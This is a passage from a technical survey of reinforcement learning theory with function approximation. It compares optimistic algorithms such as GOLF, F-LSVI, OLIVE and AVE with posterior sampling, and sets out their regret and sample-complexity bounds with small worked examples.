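GOLF is optimistic only about the initial state. In the left-right example of the first section, it could follow a candidate that correctly predicts a value of 1 on the right but predicts only 0.1 on the left, where the true value is 0.5. This underestimate causes no regret, because the candidate's policy goes right.

Bonus methods overestimate the value at every state and action, so they can work backwards one step at a time, as LSVI-UCB does, without a joint search over all steps. In the three-candidate example, before any data is collected, the highest plausible values of the two actions are 0.9 and 0.8. The function $(0.9, 0.8)$ takes its first value from $A$ and its second from $B$, and is not a candidate. This makes no difference with a single step and a single state, because both kinds of optimism choose action 1. But in a longer episode, such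 a mixed function supplies the targets for the previous step, so its Bellman update must also be in the class.

*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) assumes that the function class contains the Bellman update of every bounded function $V$ of the next state. Linear MDPs satisfy this assumption. For nonlinear classes, the assumption is much stronger than completeness, and together with a small eluder dimension it forces the transitions to have low rank.

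To see why, take $k$ state-action pairs whose next-state distributions are linearly independent. For the $i$-th pair, there is a bounded function $W$ whose mean is zero under the $i-1$ earlier distributions but not under the $i$-th. Write $W$ as the difference of two functions $V$ and $V'$ in the allowed range. The class contains the Bellman updates of both, and these agree on the earlier pairs but differ on the $i$-th. At small enough scales, each pair is therefore independent of the earlier ones in the eluder sense, so the eluder dimension is at least $k$. If the dimension is $d$, the transitions must factor through at most $d$ features, as in a linear MDP, although the learner need not know the features. GOLF avoids this restriction because it only requires the class to contain the Bellman updates of its own candidate functions.

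### Keeping a nonlinear bonus simple

F-LSVI, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, fits each $f_h$ by least squares and adds a bonus equal to the width of the confidence set, which is the largest difference between two functions in the set at a given state and action. As in LSVI-UCB, the confidence radius must cover every possible bonus function. There are too many of them here because the width depends on the whole data set, which can contain up to $TH$ points.

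F-LSVI solves this by computing the width from a small sample of the data. The sensitivity of a data point $z$ measures how much it matters for telling functions apart:

$$\max_{f, f'} \frac{\left(f(z) - f'(z)\right)^2}{\sum_{i} \left(f(z_i) - f'(z_i)\right)^2},$$

where the maximum excludes pairs that hardly disagree on the data. The algorithm keeps each point with a probability proportional to its sensitivity (up to a cap of 1), and gives rarely kept points more weight.

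With the three candidates, suppose the data contain eight pulls of action 1 and one of action 2. Only the pull of action 2 can distinguish $B$ from $C$, so its sensitivity is 1. Each pull of action 1 has sensitivity $0.25/(8 \times 0.25 + 0.16) \approx 0.116$, from the pair $A$ and $C$. The total sensitivity is about 1.93. With 80 pulls of action 1 it would be 1.99, so the expected size of the sample would barely change. Wang and colleagues prove that the total sensitivity is at most the eluder dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Uniform sampling would need far more points, because a small uniform sample would usually miss a rare but decisive point.

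The sample contains about $\dim_E \log|\mathcal{F}|$ distinct points, and describing each of them takes about $\log|\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}|$. On GOLF's reward scale, and with transitions that may differ between steps, the regret of F-LSVI is of order

$$\dim_E H \sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}| \, \log|\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}| \; T}.$$

The logarithm of the number of states can be large. There are $256^{7056}$ greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, so $\log|\mathcal{S}|$ is about 39,000 and increases the regret bound by a factor of about 200. Wang and colleagues instead use a covering number, which can be smaller because it treats states as the same if no two functions in the class distinguish them. For linear classes, their general bound is $d^2H\sqrt{T}$, and a sharper analysis of the sampling reduces it to the $d^{1.5}H\sqrt{T}$ of LSVI-UCB.

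### Variance weights and fewer policy changes

*VOQL* (Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, 2022) removes the complexity of the bonus from the leading term. It uses the same variance weights and split of the targets as LSVI-UCB++. To keep old weights valid when the targets change, it maintains two additional estimates, an "overly optimistic" one that lies above all later optimistic estimates and an "overly pessimistic" one that lies below $Q^\star$. The gap between them limits how far any future target can be from the truth.

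With this safeguard, the learner's action can depend on the states it visited earlier in the episode. The learner normally acts greedily on the optimistic estimate, but if the overly optimistic estimate exceeds this one by more than a threshold at some state, the learner follows the overly optimistic estimate for the rest of the episode.

MQL-UCB, from Zhao, He and Gu (2023), in *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, has the same leading term but acts greedily on a single optimistic function. Like LSVI-UCB++, it never lets the optimistic values rise and recomputes them rarely, but a nonlinear class has no covariance matrix whose determinant could signal when to do so. Zhao and colleagues instead measure the uncertainty of a state-action pair $z$ by

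$$D(z)^2 = \max_{f,f' \in \mathcal{F}_h} \frac{\left(f(z)-f'(z)\right)^2}{\lambda + \sum_i \left(f(z_i)-f'(z_i)\right)^2/\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the estimated variance of data point $i$. For linear functions this is essentially the squared uncertainty $u_h^2$ from least-squares value iteration. The algorithm computes $D$ from the data available at the last policy change, adds up $D(z)^2/\sigma^2$ over the points it has visited since, and changes its policy when the sum at any step reaches a threshold.

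The number of changes is of order $\dim H$, where $\dim$ is a variance-weighted version of the eluder dimension. Earlier rules based on subsampling needed order $\dim^2 H$ changes. Rare changes simplify the proof and are also useful in settings such as recommendation systems, where deploying a new policy can take weeks.

The table uses a total reward of at most 1 per episode and omits logarithmic factors, lower-order terms and constants.

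| Algorithm | Optimism | Regret | Regret for $d$ linear features | The class must contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLF | Initial state | $H\sqrt{d_{BE}\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert\, T}$ | $dH\sqrt{T}$ | Updates of its own members |
| F-LSVI | Everywhere | $\dim_E H\sqrt{\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert\log\lvert\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}\rvert\, T}$ | $d^{1.5}H\sqrt{T}$ | Updates of all bounded functions |
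| VOQL | Everywhere | $\sqrt{\dim H \log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert\, T}$ | $d\sqrt{HT}$ | The same, and second moments |
| MQL-UCB | Everywhere | $\sqrt{\dim H \log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert\, T}$ | $d\sqrt{HT}$ | The same, and second moments |

Here $d_{BE}$ is the Bellman eluder dimension. "Second moments" means that the class must also contain the expected square of the sum of the reward and $V(s_{h+1})$ for every bounded $V$, which the algorithms need to estimate variances. Both algorithms also assume an oracle that computes a simple bonus close to the true width.

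VOQL and MQL-UCB match the optimal rate of $d\sqrt{HT}$, which LSVI-UCB++ also reaches, but here too the lower-order terms delay the improvement. In the linear case, these terms are $d^6H^5$ for VOQL and $H^{2.5}d^5\sqrt{H+d^2}$ for MQL-UCB. With $d = H = 10$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they equal $10^{11}$ and about $3 \times 10^8$. GOLF's bound falls below the trivial regret of $T$ after $10^4$ episodes. MQL-UCB's bound falls below GOLF's only after about $2 \times 10^{13}$ episodes, and VOQL's after about $2 \times 10^{18}$.

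MQL-UCB's regret bound can be much smaller when the environment is nearly deterministic. The total variance of the next-step values along the learner's path can replace $T$ in the bound's leading term. In a deterministic environment this variance is zero, so only the lower-order term remains.

Large gaps in value between actions also make a problem easier, but standard optimistic methods can benefit from them only to a limited extent. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* constructs linear problems with smallest gap $\Delta_{\min}$ in which a class of optimistic algorithms has expected regret of at least order $d^2H^3/\Delta_{\min}$. These algorithms use confidence bounds that hold at every state and action, including states the learner can never reach. The constant in the lower bound is only $2^{-33}$, so the result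 concerns the scaling with $d$, $H$ and the gap. The bound does not rule out a better rate for algorithms outside this class.

### Problems without episodes

Keeping policy changes rare matters more when the interaction never restarts. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward MDPs with General Function Approximation* (He, Zhong and Yang, 2024) extends confidence-set optimism to this setting, where the benchmark for the learner's reward is the best long-run average, $J^\star$. In the value-based version of its algorithm, LOOP, each candidate is a pair $(Q, J)$ of a relative value function and an average reward. The Bellman update subtracts $J$ at every step, and the learner follows the plausible candidate with the highest $J$.

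The telescoping sum from the first section now runs over a single infinite trajectory. The intermediate values still cancel while the learner keeps the same candidate value function. When it changes candidates, the old and new value functions may differ at the current state, and this difference can add as much as the range of the values to the regret. A learner that changed its policy at every step could therefore accumulate regret proportional to time even if its Bellman errors were small.

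LOOP changes its policy only when the current candidate fits the new data badly enough. To show that this happens rarely, He, Zhong and Yang add to the generalized eluder coefficient the condition that candidates with small errors on past data must also have small total squared error on the data they then collect. The resulting regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, and the range of the optimal relative values replaces the episode length $H$.

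## Eliminating value functions by their average errors

GOLF needs completeness because it tests candidates by their squared errors, which contain noise that differs from one candidate to the next. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learner can rarely verify completeness in advance. OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination), an older algorithm that Jiang and colleagues introduced together with Bellman rank, avoids this assumption by testing candidates on their average Bellman errors, in which positive and negative errors offset each other. It needs only realizability and a low Bellman rank.

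### Why averages need no completeness

Suppose the learner has $n$ transitions at step $h$, all collected with the same policy $\pi$. For each transition, the residual of a candidate $f$ is

$$f_h(s_h,a_h) - r_h - f_{h+1}(s_{h+1}).$$

Given the state and action, the mean of this residual is the Bellman error $\mathcal{E}_h(f; s_h, a_h)$. The average of the $n$ residuals is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average Bellman error under $\pi$, and its noise shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Squaring each residual before averaging would add the variance of the target, which more data does not remove. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) still assumes completeness as well as realizability when it estimates with squared Bellman errors.

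In the double-sampling example of the previous section, an unrewarded action leads to one of two equally likely states. The true function assigns 0.5 to the action and 1 and 0 to the two states, so its residuals are $-0.5$ and $0.5$, which average to zero. The wrong candidate assigns 0.9 to the action and 0.7 to both states, so its residual is always 0.2. This nonzero average shows that the candidate is wrong even if no function in the class assigns 0.7 to the action, which is the case where GOLF could not remove it.

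Positive and negative errors can also cancel in an average. A candidate that is 0.3 too high in one state and 0.3 too low in another, equally likely state has an average error of zero, although its mean squared error is 0.09. OLIVE can keep such a candidate and still find an optimal policy. By the regret formula of the first section, the average errors along a candidate's own path sum to its predicted value minus its policy's actual value, so the prediction is correct if the errors cancel along that path. The policy is optimal if, also, $Q^\star$ is among the surviving candidates and none of them has a higher predicted value.

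This argument requires data from the candidate's own policy, which a learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) cites a proof by Foster and colleagues that in this offline setting, realizability and good data coverage together are not enough for sample-efficient learning.

### One round of OLIVE

OLIVE starts with the whole class and a target accuracy $\varepsilon$. The total reward in an episode is at most 1, and $d$ is the V-type Bellman rank. Each round has five steps:

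1. Choose the surviving candidate $f$ with the highest predicted initial value $f_1(s_1)$.
2. Run its greedy policy $\pi_f$ for order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and estimate the average Bellman error of $f$ at every step. If these estimates sum to at most $5\varepsilon/8$, stop and output $\pi_f$.
3. Otherwise, pick a step $h$ where the estimate is at least $5\varepsilon/(8H)$. At least one such step exists, because the $H$ estimates sum to more than $5\varepsilon/8$.
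4. Collect $n$ new episodes by following $\pi_f$ up to step $h$ and taking a uniformly random action there.
5. Estimate the average error of every surviving candidate at step $h$, and discard those whose estimate exceeds $\phi = \varepsilon/(12H\sqrt{d})$ in absolute value.

The last step tests each candidate $g$ on the action that $g$ itself ranks highest. With $A$ actions, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}_h(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[a_h^i = \pi_g(s_h^i)\right]\left(g_h(s_h^i,a_h^i) - r_h^i - g_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)\right).$$

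The indicator keeps only the episodes in which the random action matches the one chosen by $g$'s policy. On average, this is one episode in $A$, and the importance weight $A$ compensates for the discarded episodes. A single batch can therefore test all candidates, even if their policies differ.

OLIVE's stopping rule relies on optimism. The average error of $Q^\star$ is zero under every policy, so OLIVE never discards $Q^\star$ as long as the estimates are accurate. The chosen candidate's predicted value is therefore at least $V_1^\star(s_1)$, and any policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of this prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

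A candidate with small average errors can still have a poor policy. Suppose one action always gives reward 0 and the other always gives reward 1. A candidate that predicts 0 for both and breaks ties in favour of the first has zero average error on its own choices, but its policy gets no reward. Optimism prevents OLIVE from choosing this candidate as long as $Q^\star$ has not been eliminated. Jiang and colleagues can also weaken realizability, because the test does not use a candidate's values for actions it would not take. The class only needs to contain some candidates with zero average error under every candidate's policy, and OLIVE's guarantee is then relative to the best of them.

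### The three candidates with a threshold of 0.1

The one-step example in the first section had three candidates: $A = (0.9, 0.2)$, $B = (0.4, 0.8)$ and the true function $C = (0.4, 0.6)$. We use 0.1 as both the tolerance for stopping and the threshold for elimination, and ignore sampling noise. The table lists each candidate's average error under the possible tests.

| Candidate | V-type test, own greedy action | Q-type test, data from action 1 | Q-type test, data from action 2 |
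|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| $B$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $C$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OLIVE first runs candidate $A$, which predicts 0.9 but earns 0.4, so OLIVE starts an elimination round. In 100 random pulls, about 50 are of action 1 and 50 of action 2. The estimated average error of $A$ uses the pulls of action 1, each with weight 2, and equals $2 \times 50 \times 0.5/100 = 0.5$. The estimate for $B$ uses the pulls of action 2 and equals 0.2. Both exceed the threshold of 0.1, so this one round removes both candidates. OLIVE then runs $C$, which earns the predicted 0.6, and stops.

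A Q-type test would keep following candidate $A$ while collecting data, so it would see only action 1. Candidate $B$ has no error on that action, so it survives. It then becomes the most optimistic candidate, but its policy earns 0.6 instead of the predicted 0.8, and it is eliminated in a second round. That round causes no regret, but its episodes still count in a PAC guarantee.

### Why the number of rounds is limited

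When the V-type Bellman rank is $d$, the average error of $g$ on the states that $\pi_f$ reaches at step $h$ is an inner product $\langle X_h(f), W_h(g)\rangle$ in $d$ dimensions. If we again ignore noise and set the threshold to zero, an elimination at step $h$ keeps only the candidates $g$ with $\langle X_h(f), W_h(g)\rangle = 0$.

Suppose a survivor $f'$ later triggers another elimination at the same step. Its vector $W_h(f')$ is orthogonal to the $X_h$ vectors of all earlier eliminations at that step, but not to its own vector $X_h(f')$. So $X_h(f')$ cannot be a linear combination of the earlier ones. Each step can therefore have at most $d$ eliminations, and OLIVE stops after at most $dH$ in total, regardless of the number of candidates.

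With noise, a surviving value function may have a small average error under every earlier policy. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi handle this with the Bellman eluder dimension. If the function's average error is at most $\phi$ in each of $d$ earlier batches, the square root of its summed squared errors is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\phi$. The threshold $\phi$ contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$ to keep this below the error that triggers an elimination. Each new elimination therefore uses a distribution under which a surviving function has a large error despite its small errors under the earlier ones. The dimension limits how many times this can happen.

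The original proof by Jiang and colleagues uses a volume argument instead, similar to the analysis of the ellipsoid method in linear programming. Each elimination confines the vectors $W_h(g)$ of the remaining value functions between two parallel planes, which reduces the volume they can occupy to at most 3/5 of its previous size. This volume has a lower limit, so the number of eliminations at each step is at most of order $d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

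### The number of episodes

A weighted residual is nonzero with probability $1/A$ and has size up to order $A$, so its variance is of order $A$. Estimating the errors of all candidates to accuracy $\phi$ takes about $A\log|\mathcal{F}|/\phi^2$ episodes, or order $dH^2A\log|\mathcal{F}|/\varepsilon^2$. Multiplying by $dH$ eliminations gives the sample complexity of OLIVE, up to logarithmic factors:

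$$\frac{d^2H^3A\log|\mathcal{F}|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For contextual bandits, where $d = H = 1$, this is the optimal rate. For longer episodes, Jiang and colleagues use small tabular problems to prove a lower bound of order $dHA/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $dH^2\log|\mathcal{F}|$.

The theorem's constants are large. For a tabular problem with 10 steps, a Bellman rank of 10, four actions, 1,000 candidates, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a failure probability of 0.05, the theorem's parameters require about 35 billion episodes for each elimination and allow for about 1,800 eliminations. The theorem shows that the number of episodes can be polynomial and independent of the number of states, but it does not give a usable batch size.

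OLIVE does not need the Bellman rank as an input, because it can start with a small guess and double it whenever a run takes too many rounds. It can also handle some misspecification. If the average errors of the best candidate are only within $\theta$ of zero, a version with a higher threshold loses up to $8H\sqrt{d}\,\theta$ in addition to $\varepsilon$. With $d = H = 10$, this is about $253\,\theta$, so the guarantee is informative only if $\theta$ is below about 0.004.

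### Avoiding the factor for actions

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi analyse a Q-type version of OLIVE that follows $\pi_f$ at the tested step too and needs no importance weights. Its sample complexity is $d^2H^3\log|\mathcal{F}|/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is now the Q-type Bellman eluder dimension. It can handle infinitely many actions, as in the linear quadratic regulator, a control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. But the Q-type dimension can be very large even in a contextual bandit with two actions. The guarantee also requires the dimension to be low for distributions that come from greedy policies, whereas for GOLF it is enough that the dimension is low for either those distributions or distributions on single state-action pairs.

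*Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to the bilinear class. Its algorithm, BiLin-UCB, keeps the hypotheses whose average discrepancies on earlier batches are small and follows the one with the highest predicted value. The problem class determines whether the learner collects test data with its current policy or with uniform actions.

Two of their examples show how much is learnable without completeness. The first assumes that the probability of $\pi_f$ visiting $(s,a)$ at step $h$ has the form $\beta_h(f)^\top\phi_h(s,a)$, with $d$ features that the learner need not know. The average error of any candidate $g$ is then

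$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\left[\mathcal{E}_h(g; s_h,a_h)\right] = \beta_h(f)^\top \sum_{s,a}\phi_h(s,a)\,\mathcal{E}_h(g; s,a).$$

This is an inner product in $d$ dimensions for any $g$, so the class can consist of neural networks, as long as it contains $Q^\star$.

In the second example, both $Q^\star$ and $V^\star$ are linear in known features, $\phi(s,a)$ and $\psi(s)$. Du and colleagues contrast this with a lower bound by Weisz and colleagues, which shows that linearity of $Q^\star$ alone can require exponentially many episodes. The obstacle is that the next-step value $\max_a w^\top\phi(s,a)$ is not linear in the weights $w$. If $V^\star$ is also linear, the learner can restrict itself to pairs $(w,\theta)$ for which this maximum equals $\theta^\top\psi(s)$ in every state. The average error under any policy is then

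$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w_h - w_h^\star)^\top\phi(s_h,a_h) - (\theta_{h+1}-\theta_{h+1}^\star)^\top\psi(s_{h+1})\right],$$

which is linear in the unknown differences, so the low-rank argument applies.

### From a PAC guarantee to square-root regret

OLIVE's guarantee does not limit the reward lost during learning. The target accuracy fixes the batch sizes, so OLIVE runs a very bad policy for as many episodes as a nearly optimal one. Uniformly random actions can also lose a lot of reward, even when the learner already knows that most of them are poor. Running OLIVE first and then committing to its policy gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. *√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2019) reduces this to order $\sqrt{T}$ with AVE (Adaptive Value-function Elimination), which changes both the batch sizes and the choice of actions.

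AVE tests the optimistic candidate at tolerances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and starts an elimination as soon as it detects an error. A test at tolerance $\varepsilon'$ takes about $1/\varepsilon'^2$ episodes. The candidate has already passed the test at twice this tolerance, so by optimism its policy has regret of at most order $H\varepsilon'$ per episode. The test therefore adds regret of order $H/\varepsilon'$, which is small when the error is large. The elimination that follows uses a threshold proportional to $\varepsilon'$.

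To limit uniform actions, AVE treats the tested step as a contextual bandit, in which the state is the context and each surviving candidate maps it to an action. It first discards candidates whose actions look clearly worse than those of the current policy. It then draws a candidate from a distribution that keeps the variance of the importance weights at order $A$, and takes that candidate's action. It takes a uniformly random action only with probability about $\varepsilon'$. AVE may discard a candidate with zero Bellman error because its actions yield too little reward, but it keeps $Q^\star$, whose actions are optimal.

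At the last step of an episode, this is an ordinary bandit problem. At earlier steps, the value of an action depends on what the learner does next, so AVE relies on each candidate's own prediction for the next state. It checks these predictions by running the policies. If a check fails, some candidate must have a large Bellman error at a later step. AVE finds such a candidate by repeatedly splitting the candidates in half, then moves the elimination to that later step. It can move at most $H-1$ times before it reaches the last step, where it doesn't need the check.

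The expected regret of AVE is of order

$$dH^2\sqrt{A\,T\log^3|\mathcal{F}|}.$$

The result also requires any combination of step functions from different candidates to be a candidate too, which holds for the product classes $\mathcal{F}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{F}_H$ used here. When the bound is converted into a PAC guarantee, it is $H\log^2|\mathcal{F}|$ times larger than OLIVE's. With 10 steps and a million candidates, this factor is about 1,900. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi leave open whether similar techniques give $\sqrt{T}$ regret under low V-type Bellman eluder dimension, a weaker condition than low Bellman rank.

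### How elimination differs from GOLF

OLIVE and GOLF both follow the most optimistic candidate that has passed their tests. For OLIVE, finding this candidate is NP-hard in the worst case. The table assumes the total reward per episode is at most 1 and omits logarithmic factors other than $\log|\mathcal{F}|$. In each row, $d$ is the Bellman rank or Bellman eluder dimension of the matching type.

| Algorithm | Error tested | Completeness | Guarantee |
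|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE, V-type | Average | Not needed | $d^2H^3A\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| OLIVE, Q-type | Average | Not needed | $d^2H^3\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| AVE, V-type | Average | Not needed | Regret $dH^2\sqrt{A\,T\log^3\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert}$ |
| GOLF, V-type | Squared | Needed | $dH^3A\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
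| GOLF, Q-type | Squared | Needed | Regret $H\sqrt{d\,T\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert}$ |

The PAC bound for Q-type OLIVE is $dH$ times larger than the bound for Q-type GOLF. A single elimination in Q-type OLIVE takes as many episodes as Q-type GOLF's whole run, up to constants and logarithms. OLIVE collects a fresh batch of episodes for each elimination and uses it to test one step, while GOLF accumulates squared errors from all past episodes and tests every step at once. The ratio is only $d$ for the V-type versions, because V-type GOLF collects a separate episode for each of the $H$ steps, with a random action at that step.

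Another difference is that OLIVE never restores a discarded candidate, whereas GOLF can, because it rebuilds its set from the whole class after each episode. Suppose that in the three-candidate example GOLF uses a radius of 2.5, has already dropped candidate $A$, and now takes action 2, whose reward is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Each reward of 1 raises the loss of the true function $C$ relative to $B$ by $0.4^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.12$. After an unlucky run of 21 such rewards, the difference is 2.52, which is above the radius, so GOLF drops $C$. If the next reward is 0, the difference falls by 0.28 to 2.24, and $C$ returns.

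If Q-type OLIVE used the same 21 rewards as an elimination batch, it would estimate the average error of $C$ as $-0.4$ and permanently discard the true function. OLIVE's batches must therefore be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no elimination in the run removes $Q^\star$.

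## Posterior sampling without added optimism

OLIVE and GOLF depend on a threshold or a radius. If it is too small, the algorithm may discard the true function, and if it is too large, wrong candidates remain for many episodes. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) has no such setting. It starts with a prior over models of the environment and explores only by acting on a random draw from the posterior. Its basic guarantee holds on average over that prior.

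### One draw per episode

In each episode $t$, the learner does four things:

1. Draw one model $M_t$ of the rewards and transitions from the posterior given all earlier episodes.
2. Compute a policy $\pi_t$ that is optimal in $M_t$.
3. Follow $\pi_t$ for the whole episode.
4. Update the posterior with the new rewards and transitions.

Suppose an action leads to one of two states, and the learner has a uniform prior over the probability of the first. After three visits to the first state and one to the second, the posterior has mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.18. PSRL might draw 0.8 and plan as if that were the true probability. RLSVI draws a value function directly, without a model.

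Malcolm Strens proposed the method in 2000 as a heuristic. Osband and colleagues derived its first regret bound from one observation. Let $M^\star$ be the true model, drawn from the prior, and let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be the data before episode $t$. Given $\mathcal{D}_t$, the models $M^\star$ and $M_t$ have the same distribution, because both follow the posterior. For any function $g$ that depends only on a model and the past data,

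$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(M^\star) \mid \mathcal{D}_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[g(M_t) \mid \mathcal{D}_t\right].$$

Write $V_{h,M}^\star$ for the optimal value function of a model $M$, and $V_{h,M}^{\pi}$ for the value of a policy $\pi$ in it. Choosing $g(M) = V_{1,M}^\star(s_1)$ shows that the expected gap between the true and sampled optimal values is zero. Since $\pi_t$ is optimal in $M_t$, the expected regret of the episode is

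$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_{1,M^\star}^\star(s_1) - V_{1,M^\star}^{\pi_t}(s_1)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{1,M_t}^{\pi_t}(s_1) - V_{1,M^\star}^{\pi_t}(s_1)\right].$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown optimal policy. It is the difference between two values of the policy the learner is about to follow. By the telescoping formula in the first section, this difference equals the sum of the sampled model's Bellman errors along that policy's path.

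Osband and colleagues bound the Bellman errors using a confidence set that appears only in the proof. Since the set depends only on past data, the identity implies that the sampled model is exactly as likely to lie in it as the true model is. For tabular problems with rewards of at most 1 per step, this gives Bayesian regret of order $S\sqrt{AH^3T}$ under any prior.

### Optimism and sampling share a bound

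In bandits, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* makes the parallel exact. Let $f$ be the true reward function, $a^\star$ the best action and $a_t$ the learner's action. Take any confidence set built from past data, let $U_t(a)$ be the highest reward that its members predict for action $a$, and let $w_t(a)$ be the width of the set there, the highest prediction minus the lowest. If the set contains $f$, an optimistic learner satisfies

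$$f(a^\star) - f(a_t) \;\le\; U_t(a^\star) - f(a_t) \;\le\; U_t(a_t) - f(a_t) \;\le\; w_t(a_t).$$

The middle inequality holds because the optimist picks the action with the highest $U_t$. A posterior sampler may violate it in any given round. But $a^\star$ and $a_t$ have the same distribution given the data, so $U_t(a^\star)$ and $U_t(a_t)$ have the same expectation, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(a^\star) - f(a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(a^\star) - U_t(a^\star)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[U_t(a_t) - f(a_t)\right].$$

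Whenever the set contains $f$, the difference $f(a^\star) - U_t(a^\star)$ is at most zero. Each learner's regret is therefore at most the expected sum of the widths $w_t(a_t)$, plus a small term for the event that the set does not contain $f$. If rewards lie in $[0,1]$ and this event has probability $\delta$, the extra term is $\delta T$ for the optimist and $2\delta T$ for the sampler.

Only the optimistic algorithm has to construct a confidence set, whose shape and radius affect its behaviour and therefore its regret. The regret bound for posterior sampling holds for every valid confidence set, so a sharper set discovered later improves the guarantee without changing the algorithm. The optimistic algorithm's bound is still stronger in that it holds for each fixed $f$, while the bound for posterior sampling holds only on average over the prior.

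The eluder-dimension argument bounds the sum of the widths, so Thompson sampling has Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{\dim_E \log|\mathcal{F}|\,T}$ for a finite class. With $K$ actions and any prior, including one that correlates the actions, the Bayesian regret is at most $2K + 4\sqrt{KT(2 + 6\log T)}$ once $T$ exceeds $K$. For ten actions and a million rounds, this bound is about 117,000, or 0.12 per round.

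For linear bandits, the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling grows as $d\sqrt{T}$ without inflated noise. The worst-case proofs used inflated noise, which added a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. The Bayesian bound is also a worst-case bound if the unknown weight vector is uniform on a sphere and the actions fill the unit ball. By symmetry, posterior sampling then has the same regret for every weight vector on the sphere, so the average equals the maximum.

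### Squared widths and logarithmic regret

The shared bound changes form when the learner aims to sample varied good actions, as in fine-tuning language models on human feedback. In October 2026, *The Tilted Sampling Problem* studied a learner whose target is a Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of action $a$ is proportional to its base probability times $e^{\alpha f(a)}$, with a fixed inverse temperature $\alpha$. Regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, divided by $\alpha$, which equals the loss in a regularised reward objective.

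This objective is smooth at its maximum, so small errors have only a second-order effect. Suppose two actions have equal rewards and equal base probabilities, $\alpha = 2$, and the learner overestimates one reward by 0.1. The regret is about 0.0025, while a learner that simply maximises estimated reward can lose up to 0.1 from an error of that size.

Optimistic and posterior-sampling versions of the learner then have regret governed by the sum of squared widths. With $\beta$ for the confidence radius, both have regret of order

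$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\beta \dim_E T},\; \alpha\beta\dim_E\right\}$$

up to logarithmic factors in $T$. If $\beta\dim_E = 100$ and $\alpha = 10$, the second expression becomes smaller after 10,000 rounds. The posterior-sampling guarantee is again Bayesian, and both results assume direct reward feedback with no unknown transitions. As $\alpha$ grows, the target approaches ordinary maximisation and the logarithmic bound becomes uninformative.

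### General classes of models

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) extends the width argument to PSRL with a class $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions and a class $\mathcal{P}$ of transition functions. States are vectors, and the next state equals a mean that depends on the current state and action, plus noise. A discrete state can be written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

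The eluder dimension $d_E$ limits how often the learner can mispredict the mean next state, but regret depends on mispredicted values. The link is a Lipschitz constant $L$: if two next-state distributions have means a distance $x$ apart, their expected optimal future values differ by at most $Lx$. This is a weaker condition than a Lipschitz value function, because noise in the transitions smooths out jumps. With the noise scales treated as constants, the Bayesian regret is of order

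$$\sqrt{d_K(\mathcal{R})\, d_E(\mathcal{R})\, HT} \;+\; \mathbb{E}[L]\sqrt{d_K(\mathcal{P})\, d_E(\mathcal{P})\, HT}.$$

The Kolmogorov dimension $d_K$ measures how fast the logarithm of the covering number grows as the approximation becomes finer, and it plays the role of $\log|\mathcal{F}|$. Unlike in the bandit proof, the errors are multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the sampled model, which has the same expectation as the true model's constant by the posterior-matching identity. The learner also cannot update within an episode, so it may encounter the same kind of surprise up to $H$ times before updating. This raises the count of widths above $\varepsilon$ from $(4\beta/\varepsilon^2 + 1)\dim_E$ to $(4\beta/\varepsilon^2 + H)\dim_E$.

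For linear systems with quadratic costs and $n$-dimensional states, the rate is $n^2\sqrt{HT}$ times constants that depend on the system. Osband and Van Roy also outline an optimistic algorithm with a similar worst-case bound, but describe it as computationally intractable even with an approximate planner.

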